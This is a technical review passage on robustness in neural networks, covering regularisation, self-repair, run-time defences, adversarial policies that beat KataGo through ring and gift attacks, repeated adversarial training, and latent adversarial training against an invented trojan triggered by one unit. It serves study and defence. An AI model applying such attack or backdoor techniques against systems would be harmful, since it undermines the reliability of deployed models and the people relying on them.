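An invented example with two weights shows when gradient descent would weaken a protected part. Two paths contribute $a$ and $b$ to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is

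$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2.$$

The gradient is $a+b-1$ for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount. Suppose $a$ starts at 0 and $b$ at 0.9. The output is 0.1 too low, both weights gain 0.05, and learning stops at $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.95$. The loss is now zero, but losing $b$ would leave an output of only 0.05. Path $a$ is weak because $b$ already supplied most of the output, not because $a$ decayed.

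Adding a small weight penalty, $\tfrac{0.01}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, makes both weights settle at $1/2.01 \approx 0.4975$, so losing either path leaves about half the output. With a step size of 0.1, the output is almost correct after 20 steps, but the difference between the two weights takes about 700 steps to halve.

The penalty acts like the price of a disk. On its own, $b$ would settle at 0.99, so having a second path does weaken it, much as Frank's argument predicts. The effect is much stronger if the second path has a smaller penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 on $a$ and 0.01 on $b$, the weights settle at about 0.91 and 0.09. Path $b$ falls to about a tenth of its original strength while the output stays almost correct, and losing $a$ would expose the decay. In a real network, a path with a larger input can incur a smaller penalty because it needs a smaller weight to produce the same output.

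### How training differs from evolution

In an evolving population, new mutations arise every generation. Many damage working parts, so a part can deteriorate as soon as selection stops removing them. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, and only in ways that lower the loss on the current batch of data, so it stops changing the network once the error is gone.

Training on random batches adds noise, but this noise also comes from gradients. If other components fully cancel a weight's effect on every example, its gradient is zero in every batch, so the noise doesn't change it. A weight penalty can still shrink it, because the penalty applies whether or not the weight is useful. Frank gives two causes of decay. The preference for parts that use fewer resources has a counterpart in training with a weight penalty, but the build-up of random damage has no close counterpart. Later training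 on a different task might come closest, because it changes weights for reasons unrelated to the original task, and backup components could keep the damage from showing up in the original tests.

Frank suggests that repeated layers of protection may have given living things densely connected control systems resembling deep neural networks, and that such systems may adapt especially well. He doesn't claim that gradient descent causes decay.

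Researchers can also evolve networks through mutation and selection instead of training them. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where people breed computer-generated pictures by choosing the ones they like. Every picture in the study had some canalised dimensions of variation. In one, mutations could change the size of an object, the size of its shadow, or the spotlight. Canalisation can therefore arise in evolved networks, but the study did not measure whether any protected part had become worse.

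### Parts that never learn

There is very little direct evidence that protection makes parts of trained networks decay. Most studies of self-repair measure it in finished networks, so they can't show whether the protected components used to work better. There is more evidence that a part may fail to develop when another part already does the job.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one way this happens. Suppose every training image of a cow shows grass, but only some show the animal's shape clearly. The network learns to use the grass first, and this slows its learning of the shape. The reason lies in the usual loss for two classes, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is large when the network is confidently right. An example pushes on the output with a strength of

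$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is 0.5 when $m = 0$ and 0.0067 when $m = 5$, so once grass alone has raised the margin to 5, the image contributes about 1/75 as much to learning the shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network that separates two groups of points in a plane. When only a curved boundary could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the groups. After that, the network barely used the vertical coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points, which makes errors under small perturbations more likely. Longer training, a weight penalty and dropout did not correct this.

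A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did work. It keeps the margins from growing large, so the examples continue to supply a gradient for the weaker feature. The weight penalty may have failed because the two coordinates, unlike the paths in the first version of the invented example, needed different amounts of weight to produce the same output. Starvation can also be useful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one remains reliable on new data.

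An early advantage can also determine which part of a network learns the features. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) trained a network with two parallel four-layer pathways. When the researchers switched off one pathway for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned all the features. They saw similar effects in networks with nonlinear layers.

### Drift towards a more even split

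A network whose loss is already low may keep moving between solutions that fit the data equally well, which could let an unneeded part weaken. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the opposite effect in networks made of parallel paths, where large training steps move the paths back towards equal strength. With small steps, one path takes over. If two paths have 20 layers each and one starts 10 per cent stronger, the stronger path initially grows about $1.1^{19} \approx 6$ times as fast.

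Large steps prevent this by making the single-path solution unstable. If the strengths must add up to 1, the sharpest curvature of the loss at a solution is

$$\lambda = L\sum_h \sigma_h^{\,2-2/L}.$$

For 20 layers, the curvature is 20 when one path does all the work and about 10.7 when two paths share the work equally. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only where the curvature is at most about $2/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.15$ the limit is 13.3, so training cannot settle on the single-path solution. The output swings above and below its target, and strength gradually moves from the dominant path to the weaker one until the curvature is low enough.

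Losing the dominant path then does less harm than before. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in small nonlinear networks with two paths. Their proofs cover only simplified linear networks, so whether large language models rebalance this way is an open question. The effect also depends on depth. In the invented example, each path has a single layer and the curvature is 2 for every split, so larger steps would not make the weights more equal.

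### An ability that fades during training

The clearest case of an ability declining unnoticed comes from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can label a new item using labelled examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or information stored in its weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that in-context learning first appeared and then faded as recall from the weights improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline. Earlier researchers had stopped training before in-context learning peaked, so the ability could have seemed permanent.

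This resembles Frank's argument, because the ability faded even when it was enough to solve the training task. But the second strategy may have been better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that a shift to memorisation is unsurprising if memorisation achieves a lower loss.

Blocking the competing strategy would test whether in-context learning survives without it, but could also prevent in-context learning from appearing. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) show that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning is a hybrid that uses both the weights and the prompt, and that the two share parts of their circuitry. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the hybrid. They also found another setup in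 which in-context learning persisted, so its decline is not inevitable.

### Removing a safety shield

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, allows a more direct test of what happens when protection is removed. The protection can be a shield, a separate program that blocks actions it rates as too dangerous. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next few moves and always allows the safest available action. Once such a shield is removed, agents trained with it could be less safe than agents trained without it, because it kept them out of situations that might have taught them caution.

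*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes still performed better than unshielded agents after the researchers switched it off. The shield had helped them reach a rare reward early, so they had learned what to aim for. Removing the shield gradually worked better still. Some safety violations remained, but considerably fewer than among agents that never had a shield.

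The shield was present from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether protection erodes a skill that an agent already has. To test that, researchers could train an agent to avoid danger without a shield, add one, continue training, and then remove it. A control agent would receive the same further training without the shield. If the previously shielded agent then behaved less safely than the control, that would be direct evidence of the decay Frank describes.

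## Regularisation during training compared with other sources of stability

Regularisation adds a constraint or noise during training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and its effect stays in the weights after training. A safety shield runs alongside the agent and protects it only while switched on. A network's stability can also come from its architecture, spare units, the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach, or extra processing at run time. Any of these can raise a robustness score, but they leave different faults in place.

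### Small input noise as a penalty on sensitivity

One of the oldest regularisers adds fresh random noise to every input during training. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that small noise has the same effect as penalising the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input.

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has independent entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise,

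$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. Now insert this into the loss and average over the noise. The terms with a single $\varepsilon$ average to zero, $(\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, and $\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$ averages to $\sigma^2\Delta f$, where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each input. Without the higher powers of $\sigma$, the result is

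$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(f(x+\varepsilon)-y\big)^2 \approx \tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big(f(x)-y\big)\Delta f(x).$$

The last term drops out at the minimum, because a well-fitted network outputs the average target for each input, so $f(x)-y$ averages to nearly zero. (Bishop prints half this coefficient for the last term, which does not affect the conclusion.) The remaining terms are the ordinary loss and a penalty of $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to output those averages.

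For example, let $f(x) = 3x$, with one training input $x = 1$ and target $y = 3$. If the noise is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability, the output is 3.3 or 2.7, and the loss is 0.045 either way. The formula gives the same number, $\tfrac{0.01}{2}\times 3^2 = 0.045$. A line with a slope of 1 through the same point has a penalty of 0.005, so training with noise favours the flatter line.

Developers can also add the gradient penalty to the loss directly, which Bishop suggested as a practical alternative to noise. The term "gradient penalty" can also refer to a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights, which limits how much the output changes when the weights change. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) studies this second kind.

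Bishop derived a similar penalty for classifiers. With two labels, a score $s(x)$ and a predicted probability $p$, it amounts to

$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s(x)\|^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$. Doubling every score does not move the decision boundary, but at $p = 0.99$ it makes the penalty about 24 times smaller. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more confident, without moving any error further from the data.

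### Where the guarantee ends

The penalty depends only on slopes at the training inputs. Suppose those inputs are $x = 0$ with label 0 and $x = 1$ with label 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Three networks each jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, one at 0.2, one at 0.5 and one at 0.8. All three fit the data and have a slope of zero at both inputs. Noise reaches the jump at 0.2 or 0.8 in only about 3 of 100,000 draws, so training hardly distinguishes between the networks. If the true boundary is at 0.5, the network that jumps at 0.2 is wrong everywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, and a test with the same noise would almost certainly miss this.

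The penalty also applies only in the directions of the noise. In general it is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)^2$, which is zero for any part of the gradient perpendicular to the noise. Natural data often lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and ordinary Gaussian noise points almost entirely away from it. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) confined the noise to directions along the surface and showed that it then penalises only that part of the gradient. On strongly curved surfaces, such as a rolled-up sheet, their noise improved accuracy on new data. But this training does nothing to flatten the network's response in directions that leave the surface, which an attacker can still use.

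Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the inputs, has the same limits. If $t$ is the change in pixel values when a photograph moves slightly sideways, training on small random shifts penalises $(t\cdot\nabla f)^2$ and has no direct effect on the network's response to colour. Pasting cows onto random backgrounds would make grass useless for recognising them, but brightening the photographs would not.

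### Weight decay and dropout favour different solutions

Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. For a linear model without a constant term, the input gradient is the weight vector, so weight decay with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ equals the noise penalty. The connection is weaker in deeper networks. A path through two layers with weights $a$ and $b$ has slope $ab$, which is at most $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, so small weights keep the slope small. But normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size, so halving all the weights just before such a layer barely changes the output. Weight decay there can therefore shrink the weights without making the network less sensitive to its input.

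The original version of dropout, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), switched off a new random half of the units for each training example. A unit that helps only when particular other units are active is then often useless, so training favours units that help in many combinations. The paper also describes dropout as an efficient way to average a huge number of different networks.

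In linear regression, one can calculate the effect exactly. Let dropout remove each input with probability $p$ and divide the remaining ones by $1-p$, so that the average input $\tilde x$ is still $x$. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12(w\cdot\tilde x-y)^2 = \tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2 + \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2.$$

*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes dropout as weight decay with a separate coefficient for each feature. Ordinary weight decay penalises the weight $w_i$, whereas dropout penalises the feature's contribution $w_ix_i$.

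The difference affects how much the cow classifier relies on grass. Suppose the animal's shape supplies an input of 1, the grass supplies 3, and the output should be 1. Among the weights that fit exactly, weight decay and input noise favour 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for grass, so 90 per cent of the output comes from the grass. Dropout on the two inputs favours weights of 0.5 and 0.17, so each contributes half. On a beach with no grass, the first model's output falls to 0.1 and the second's to 0.5.

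Dropout probably gives a real image classifier much less protection than this, because many units can share a shortcut. Grass, for example, covers thousands of pixels and is likely to activate many units, so the network can still detect it with half of them switched off.

### Dropout as a proposed cause of backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, and the margin between the two names fell by only 5 per cent. They suggested that dropout was responsible, because it trains a model to work with some of its parts missing. GPT-2's developers did use dropout, at a rate of 0.1.

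As a rough calculation, if dropout removed the contribution of each of the three main heads independently with a probability of 0.1, at least one would be missing in 27 per cent of examples, but all three in only 0.1 per cent. Dropout would thus often reward a head that can compensate for one missing head, but rarely one that can replace all three, which is the ability Wang and colleagues tested.

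The backup heads also don't seem to have developed specifically as backups. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like the main heads, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads start copying names when given the main heads' usual input, which fits their idea that later heads perform a task when earlier heads haven't done it.

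The strongest evidence against the dropout hypothesis comes from the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied. The model repaired itself even though its developers used neither dropout nor stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random during training. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still strengthen it, or may have caused the backups in GPT-2 small. Llama-7B, where Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair, may be a second example, since its developers do not report using dropout.

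McGrath and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call "natural dropout". If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, performance suffers less in a network that can compensate. They stress that this is a conjecture. Testing it would require saving the weights often enough to catch components breaking and recovering.

### Architecture and spare width

Residual connections provide some stability regardless of how a network is trained. Each layer adds to a running sum, so removing one layer leaves the contributions of the earlier layers intact. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers which found that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks and their layers often don't depend on one another.

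Normalisation can offset part of an ablation by rescaling what remains. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but came to see this part of it as a side effect of how normalisation is calculated. They suggest holding the normalisation at its original value during the ablation to keep this effect out of the measurement. Rescaling cannot restore information the ablated component supplied, so a fact may be lost even though the logits look normal.

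Another possible source of stability is spare width, meaning more units than the task needs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) cites proofs that, under certain assumptions, small networks cannot fit their training data with a smooth function. Extra units may therefore be necessary for robustness. The paper also shows that they are not sufficient, because gradient descent can reach a fragile solution at any width.

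### What gradient descent favours without a regulariser

Many settings of the weights fit the same data, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others even without an added penalty. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Many researchers believe it explains why networks with more weights than training examples can still be accurate on new data.

Frei and colleagues study networks with two layers,

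$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

and labels $y = \pm1$. They assume a logistic or exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier mathematicians had proved that once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every example } i.$$

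Training tends towards small weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. This places the boundary as far as possible from the data in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a two-layer network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that when training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, training produces a non-robust network even though a robust one exists that fits the same data. A single small perturbation, added for one label and subtracted for the other, changes the network's label for every training example. The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions and covers only the training examples. In experiments with larger data sets, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels, and widening the network did not change the perturbation size needed.

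Frei and colleagues extended the result to new data and much larger training sets. They assume the data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with centres of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles. Each label must account for a fixed share of the clusters, and the training set needs at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples. With high probability, the trained network then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ in length changes nearly all its labels. Another network with the same structure is just as accurate, and changing its labels takes perturbations longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

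The gap is large when $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $k = 1{,}600$ and the clusters are very compact. The robust network has one unit per cluster, active only near that cluster, and an input at a cluster's centre must move at least 500 to change label. A simpler rule adds up the evidence from all 1,600 cluster directions. Its output at each centre is $\pm1$ and its slope is $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.04$, so moving the input 25 in the steepest direction is enough to change the label. A random perturbation would typically have to be a thousand times longer, so noise tests would miss the weakness. Trained networks do not follow this rule exactly, but Frei and colleagues prove that they share its sensitivity to all the cluster directions.

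Training may favour the simple, fragile rule because its weights are much smaller. If both networks output $\pm1$ at the centres, the squared weights add up to about 0.16 for the simple rule and about 3,200 for the robust network. Nearly all of the difference comes from the constants $b_j$ that keep each unit inactive away from its own cluster. Weight decay also favours small weights, so it seems unlikely to correct the problem.

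Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be robust on compact clusters, so the data don't cause the fragility. But real images don't form such clusters, and most networks have more than the two layers the theorems assume. The theorems prove that high accuracy and fragility can have the same cause, but not how often they do in practice.

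### Protection added at run time

Input cleaning, ensembles and averaging over noisy copies of the input leave the trained weights unchanged. Developers can add them to an existing network without retraining it, but any errors in the network remain.

The protection a cleaner gives depends on the classifier behind it. Räber and colleagues placed the realistic version of the compression model CRDR in front of two image classifiers and used the most effective attack they had found. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 34.5 per cent at 4/255, 21.2 at 8/255 and 8.0 at 16/255. With a vision transformer, it was 28.3, 14.9 and 2.5 per cent. These accuracies are probably overestimates, since attacks with more steps did considerably more damage to the same defence.

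Averaging over noisy copies means classifying many versions of an image, each with fresh noise, and taking the most common label. If an image lies in a small region that the network misclassifies, and only 5 per cent of the noisy copies fall in that region, the vote corrects the error. But if the decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the vote always agrees with the original network, because the noise is symmetric.

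The share of copies that agree can still provide a guarantee. If a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the share with the majority label is $q = \Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Hence

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of it and taking a majority vote over their labels. For any classifier, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than a radius $r$ can change the vote. The proof shows that a flat decision boundary is the worst case. The radius depends on the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, and the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, $q$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.99$, $r$ is 0.58. The tester has to estimate $q$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It also doesn't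 ensure that the label is right. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a cow on a beach are labelled "camel", small perturbations provably cannot correct the mistake.

An ensemble takes a vote among several networks. If three networks each misclassify 10 per cent of inputs, the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent when their errors are independent, but on 10 per cent when all three fail on the same inputs. Ensembles of retrained copies can thus remove failures that vary with the random seed, but not a shortcut that every copy has learned. They can also conceal a bad member, because the vote may stay correct when one of three networks fails under a new condition. Developers will notice that failure only if they record disagreements between the networks.

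### Switching each source off

A regulariser's effect is already in the weights once training ends, so removing it then changes nothing at first, whereas removing a run-time defence takes effect immediately. The table compares the sources of stability, using "failure" in the same sense as the examples above.

| Source | Failures it can remove | Failures it leaves or conceals | When switched off |
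|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Some steep responses that need large weights | Shortcuts based on strong clues | No immediate change, but further training may undo the effect |
| Input noise, input-gradient penalty | Steep responses at the training data | Errors further away or in other directions; strong shortcuts | As for weight decay |
| Dropout | Dependence on single units | Shortcuts shared by many units; may hide damage to one unit | As for weight decay |
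| Data augmentation | Errors under the chosen changes | Errors under other changes | As for weight decay |
| Residual connections, normalisation | Collapse when one layer fails | Lost information; can make ablated parts look unimportant | The network usually needs retraining |
| Spare width | Errors due to too few units | Fragile solutions that training still favours | Depends on which units the developer removes |
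| Implicit bias | Overfitting, in the settings studied | Small perturbations that work on many inputs | Impossible in a finished network; another training method may give another solution |
| Input cleaning | Some perturbations, before they reach the network | The network's own errors; may mask gradients | The original errors return at once |
| Noisy copies, ensembles | Small pockets of error; errors that differ between members | Shared errors; can hide a weak member | The errors of the single network return at once |

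Testing the complete system can't show which of these sources makes it robust. If developers later remove the cleaning step to save time, the earlier robustness score no longer applies, even though the network's weights and its accuracy on ordinary images may be unchanged.

### Experiments that separate the sources

The clearest way to isolate a regulariser's effect is to train the same network with and without it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) makes this comparison for dropout in BERT and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was also worse than not using it. Liu and colleagues note that a single pass through the data causes little overfitting,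 so dropout had little to prevent.

Liu and colleagues also tried to edit facts stored in the BERT models. Across five seeds, one editing method, MEND, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. Another, ReFT, showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit. But difficulty in editing is only indirect evidence of this redundancy, and they did not measure self-repair. Ablating the same heads in models trained with and without dropout would directly test the link between dropout and self-repair.

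*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) made a similar comparison in reinforcement learning, training agents on six navigation and driving tasks with and without randomly masking some of their inputs or internal features. Masking slowed early progress, but the final scores were similar or slightly higher and varied less. Agents with similar scores could still differ greatly in how well they perform when a sensor fails, which only a test with missing sensors can measure.

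*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) separated the effects of training from those of architecture in detectors for earthquakes and machine vibrations. The data were 28,462 short recordings with eight sensor channels each. During training, "sensor dropout" set each channel to zero with a probability of 0.2. One detector, CEPHALON, had eight parallel branches and three output heads. The others were simpler networks trained the same way. On clean recordings, every detector had an AUC of about 0.99.

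The simple detectors did as well as CEPHALON when sensors failed but much worse under noise, a weakness that was not apparent on clean recordings. When the noise had nearly twice the power of the signal, CEPHALON's AUC was 0.939, while two simple convolutional networks scored between 0.532 and 0.572, little better than guessing.

Kurosawa then increased the noise to about three times the signal's power and removed CEPHALON's advantages one at a time. The complete detector scored 0.899. Using a single branch and a single head reduced its lead over the simple detectors only modestly, while training without sensor dropout lowered the score to 0.603. Kurosawa concludes that the robustness to noise comes mainly from the training method and secondarily from redundancy.

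That conclusion holds within CEPHALON, but the simple networks were trained with the same sensor dropout and still failed. The method's effectiveness must therefore depend on something in CEPHALON's architecture. Perhaps sensor dropout encourages a detector to combine all eight channels, and only some architectures do this well. If the signal is the same in every channel and the noise is independent, averaging eight channels cuts the noise power to an eighth.

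The two removals are also not equivalent, because Kurosawa retrained the detector without sensor dropout but switched off the redundant branches only after training. CEPHALON had trained with random branches and heads missing, so the remaining branch had already learned to work without the others. A network with only one branch from the start might have learned something different.

Run-time defences allow a cleaner comparison because the classifier stays the same. Räber and colleagues could change CRDR's realism setting without changing either network's weights. At 8/255, the ResNet-50 scored 21.2 per cent with high realism and 8.6 per cent with low realism. By contrast, *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) applies dropout at run time to 19 transformers, with 100 random passes per input. The results can be used to rank the models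 by their tolerance of random damage, but the models differ in too many ways for the ranking to show why some tolerate it better.

Training with several seeds matters most when the ordinary scores are tied, because a single run can then mislead, as the retrained copies of ResNet-50 showed. Kurosawa averaged the results over three draws of noise, which doesn't show how much they would vary between retrained detectors. A more complete experiment would train CEPHALON, a one-branch version and the simple networks, each with and without sensor dropout and with several seeds. It could measure how much of the robustness comes from training, how much from architecture, and how much appears only when the two are combined.

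## What happens when known failures are trained away

Regularisation doesn't target any particular failure, but once developers have found one, they can train the network on examples of it until the errors stop. This may remove whatever caused the errors, or it may only teach the network to handle examples like the ones it saw. The network will handle the old examples correctly in either case, so developers need to test it on new examples of the same failure, preferably from a search that doesn't start from the old ones.

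### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

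In self-play, each side benefits from the other's mistakes, so training this way might be expected to remove weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for any that remained in KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the weights or gradients.

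The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This stopped the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before.

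Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a new adversary that exploits a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around another group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. This adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, which is already a superhuman level. It also won 72 per cent against the unpatched program at ten million visits, so the patch can't have created the weakness, which was already a latent failure mode of the original network.

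The adversary loses to most amateur Go players, but it also beat other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned to beat several such programs with the same strategy, without help from a computer. A fault in one set of weights would not explain these wins.

### Training KataGo against the ring attack

The rule against early passing removed the first failure completely because it covers every case. Banning rings would make less sense because many are harmless, so KataGo's developer turned to training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. As online players found other versions, the developer added those too, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

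The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But the adversary began to win again when Wang and colleagues continued training it against one of these networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues did the same with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any training on rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
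| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network, but it lost more often to its new adversary. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks on the December network. The May 2024 network, the latest that Tseng and colleagues tested, then lost to an attack with a larger ring.

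In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The mistake is strange because one of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. If they had started only from the known attack, they might have found nothing but variations of it.

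### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official training.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as KataGo, won 42 per cent of games against the final KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. A developer who tested only against the earlier adversaries would have wrongly thought the problem almost solved.

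The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate networks and did not use rings at the start. It still learned a ring attack, with less than 5 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits. Nine rounds of training had made KataGo resistant to many ring attacks but had not removed their common cause.

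The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and every version about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understands that a ring can be captured like any other group can apply that knowledge to all of them. KataGo's networks seem to have learned something narrower, since success against one version carried over poorly to the next.

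Some of the middle rounds also made the KataGo networks look more robust than they were. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight won few games against the networks they were attacking, but the ninth adversary beat all of those networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer until it played at a professional level, but it also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. They now suspect self-play is responsible, because two copies of a network with the same weakness are unlikely to expose it.

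### Whether the attacks became harder to find

The results provide some evidence that training made successful attacks rarer. The adversary's win rate fell from 97 per cent against the 2022 network to 56 per cent against the May 2024 network, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may narrow the range of attacks. The comparison is rough because the later network also searched 16 times as much, and more search generally helps KataGo. When KataGo searched a lot, the nine-round defence also made it harder to attack than the 2022 network.

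With less search, however, the nine rounds did not increase the computation needed for an attack. At 256 visits, the separate adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games after about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

A narrower failure is less likely to come up in ordinary games, which helps if nobody is looking for it. But testers who play ordinary games or repeat old attacks are also less likely to find it, while an attacker can still train a new adversary with little compute.

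### Perturbing activations to reach unknown failures

KataGo's developer and Tseng and colleagues all needed examples of the failure. Latent adversarial training tries to do without them by perturbing the network's activations instead of its inputs. If $h$ is the early part of the network and $g$ the late part, Casper and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

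Ordinary adversarial training would add $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$ instead.

An invented trojan shows why this could work without the trigger. Suppose the trojan acts through one unit, whose activation $u$ is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the trigger is present. The margin in favour of the correct label is

$$m = 4 - wu,$$

with $w = 1$. The trigger lowers the margin from 4 to −6, which changes the label. Further training on ordinary inputs can't repair this, because $u = 0$ makes the gradient with respect to $w$ zero. Attacks on the input fail too if no small change to the input activates the unit.

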